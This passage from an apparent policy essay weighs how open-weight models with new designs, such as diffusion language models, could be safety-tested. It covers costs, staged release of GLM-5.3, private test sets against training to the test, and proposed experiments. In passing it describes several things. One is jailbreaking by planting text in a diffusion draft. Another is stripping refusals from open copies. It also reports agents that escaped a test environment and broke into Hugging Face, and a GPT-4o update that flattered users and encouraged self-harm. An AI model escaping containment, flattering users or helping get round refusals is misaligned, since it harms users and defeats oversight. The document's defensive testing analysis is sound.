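Real answers may be longer. Across seven benchmarks, DiffusionGemma averaged 829 tokens per answer without step-by-step reasoning and 4,001 with it. With reasoning, the same 6,000 answers would total 24 million tokens and take about four and a half hours at the technical report's average speed. Running all 48 passes every time, instead of letting the model stop early, would take about four times as long.

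Assuming the chip rents for $3 an hour, four and a half hours cost about $14. The tester also needs a judge. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists Z.AI's prices as $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written. At those prices, GLM-5.3 could read all 24 million tokens and write a 100-token verdict on each answer for about $36.

Long prompts make the minimum more expensive for hybrids. If each of the 6,000 prompts contained 100,000 tokens of earlier conversation, the model would process 600 million tokens, which would cost $840 at the same price. Reusing the stored conversation between requests could reduce this cost considerably.

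Staff time will usually cost more than computing. Checking 300 of the judge's verdicts at two minutes each takes ten hours, and an engineer might need weeks to adapt attack software to an unfamiliar design. The first developer to use a design would bear most of that cost, unless a public body paid for the software and published it.

Capability tests are much larger. Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 up to six hours for each of 869 exploitation tasks. If every task took the full time, the total would be 5,214 hours, or a little over two days with 100 tasks running at once. At the 115 tokens a second that Z.AI used in its calculations, the model would write at most 2.2 billion tokens, costing about $9,500 at the list price. Repeatedly reading code and earlier steps would add to that cost.

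These tests also need secure facilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that agents OpenAI was evaluating on the same set of tasks escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A small developer should not run such a test on an ordinary office network.

Few prices for expert testing have been published. As an illustration, ten specialists working for ten days at $1,000 a day each would cost $100,000, which is consistent with the six-figure evaluation that CaseMark's chief executive fears. Under the graduated scheme, a university with a weak experimental model would instead pay perhaps a few hundred dollars for computing, plus the cost of staff time. Developers whose models approach the frontier would bear most of the expense.

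### Who should test, and when

Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 shows how a developer can have a model tested between announcing it and publishing its weights. On 14 August 2026, the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the weights were on Hugging Face by 28 August.

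The outside testers came from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and from security companies such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the trials uncovered 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. Finding them early lets software makers begin repairs before anyone can download the model, although two weeks is short for that many flaws.

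The trials provide more evidence about GLM-5.3's abilities than about its safeguards. Z.AI's model card gives the hacking scores but no results from the safety evaluation, so a reader cannot tell from it what changed during the delay. Z.AI also chose its own testers. The licence adds little protection. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), it requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service; a criminal group would not apply for a review anyway.

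Opinions differed on how dangerous the release was. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". A joint US and UK evaluation in July had been more reassuring about Kimi K3, which did not run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so in 20 on average. But in Z.AI's own tests GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on that benchmark and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, so the July result is poor evidence about GLM-5.3.

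Developers can also offer a model on their own servers before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues describe how OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. During a hosted trial, the developer of an open-weight model can still withdraw a flawed version for every user.

A hosted trial would miss some problems with diffusion models, because most of its users couldn't edit the draft or change the sampler. A few outside testers would need the weights, under secure conditions. Tse and colleagues likewise argue that auditors can study tampering only with full access to a model's weights and internal activity. But the chance of a leak grows with the number of people who receive the weights early.

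The developer is best placed to run the minimum tests because it knows the sampler and can fix any problems it finds. An independent group could repeat a random sample of these tests to discourage careless or selective reporting. At the full level, outsiders should choose some of the tests and publish their own findings. Two weeks is probably enough for the automated tests, but an uplift trial could take much longer and might have to start on an earlier version of the model.

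Testers will still miss some flaws, so developers need a way to reach users after release. Apertus 1.5 has a gated download that records each user's agreement to its acceptable-use policy and lets the team send users updates, such as warnings of new attacks. People who get copies elsewhere would not receive these updates.

### Training to the test and relabelling

If the test set is published, a developer could train a model to refuse its 300 requests without making the model any safer on others. Even an honest developer can build a defence that works mainly on the developer's own tests. For example, the defence that Xie and colleagues built for LLaDA did much worse when Yamabe and Sakuma tested it.

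Regulators could publish the test method but keep some of the test requests private. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of 200 public requests and 15% of 100 private ones of similar difficulty. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, so the developer would have to explain it. Google already takes a similar precaution when testing capabilities. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* includes two private benchmarks that it describes as "unleaked". For safety tests, an outside group would have to write the private requests, run them on machines where the developer can't see them, and replace them regularly.

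Training on the attacks can still help, as recovery alignment did for LLaDA. Testing with the private requests would show whether the protection extends beyond the training examples.

If a requirement covered a list of named architecture families, developers could avoid it by relabelling their models. That would be harder if they had to answer questions about how a model works. A developer can call DiffusionGemma a transformer, but it can't truthfully deny that later words in a block can influence earlier ones. Outsiders can check this once the weights are released, and a regulator could penalise a false answer even though it couldn't recall the model.

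A developer could still avoid the rule by training a model to generate text by diffusion, publishing it with software that generates only one token at a time, and leaving someone else to supply the diffusion sampler. The rule should therefore cover every generation method the developer trained the weights for, including any it doesn't advertise.

### Experiments that would show whether the requirement is worthwhile

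The most useful experiment would take 20 public open-weight models with new designs, run the existing jailbreak tests on them properly, and then run tests adapted to each design. Researchers would count the models with a serious flaw that only the adapted tests revealed. If they found none among 20 representative models, the true share of models with such flaws would probably be below 14%, because a share of 14% would produce that result only about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even a small share could justify the minimum tests, given their cost, but it would be a weak reason to require more expensive tests based on architecture alone.

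A second experiment would separate the effects of architecture from those of training. Researchers could train small autoregressive, diffusion and hybrid models on the same text and safety examples, training several models of each design because training runs vary. If models of the same design differed as much as models of different designs, regulators would have little reason to single out new architectures.

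It would also help to know which method an unskilled attacker would use. Researchers could train a diffusion model to refuse certain harmless questions, then ask volunteers to get answers to them. Some volunteers would plant text in the draft, and others would look for a copy of the model without refusals or make one with public tools. If the second group succeeded just as quickly, the adapted jailbreak tests would mainly protect people who use products built on the model.

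Finally, developers who stage their releases could record every flaw testers find, whether they repair it before publishing the weights, and whether the repair still works when outsiders attack it. If they repaired few flaws, publishing the test results would achieve about as much as delaying the release.
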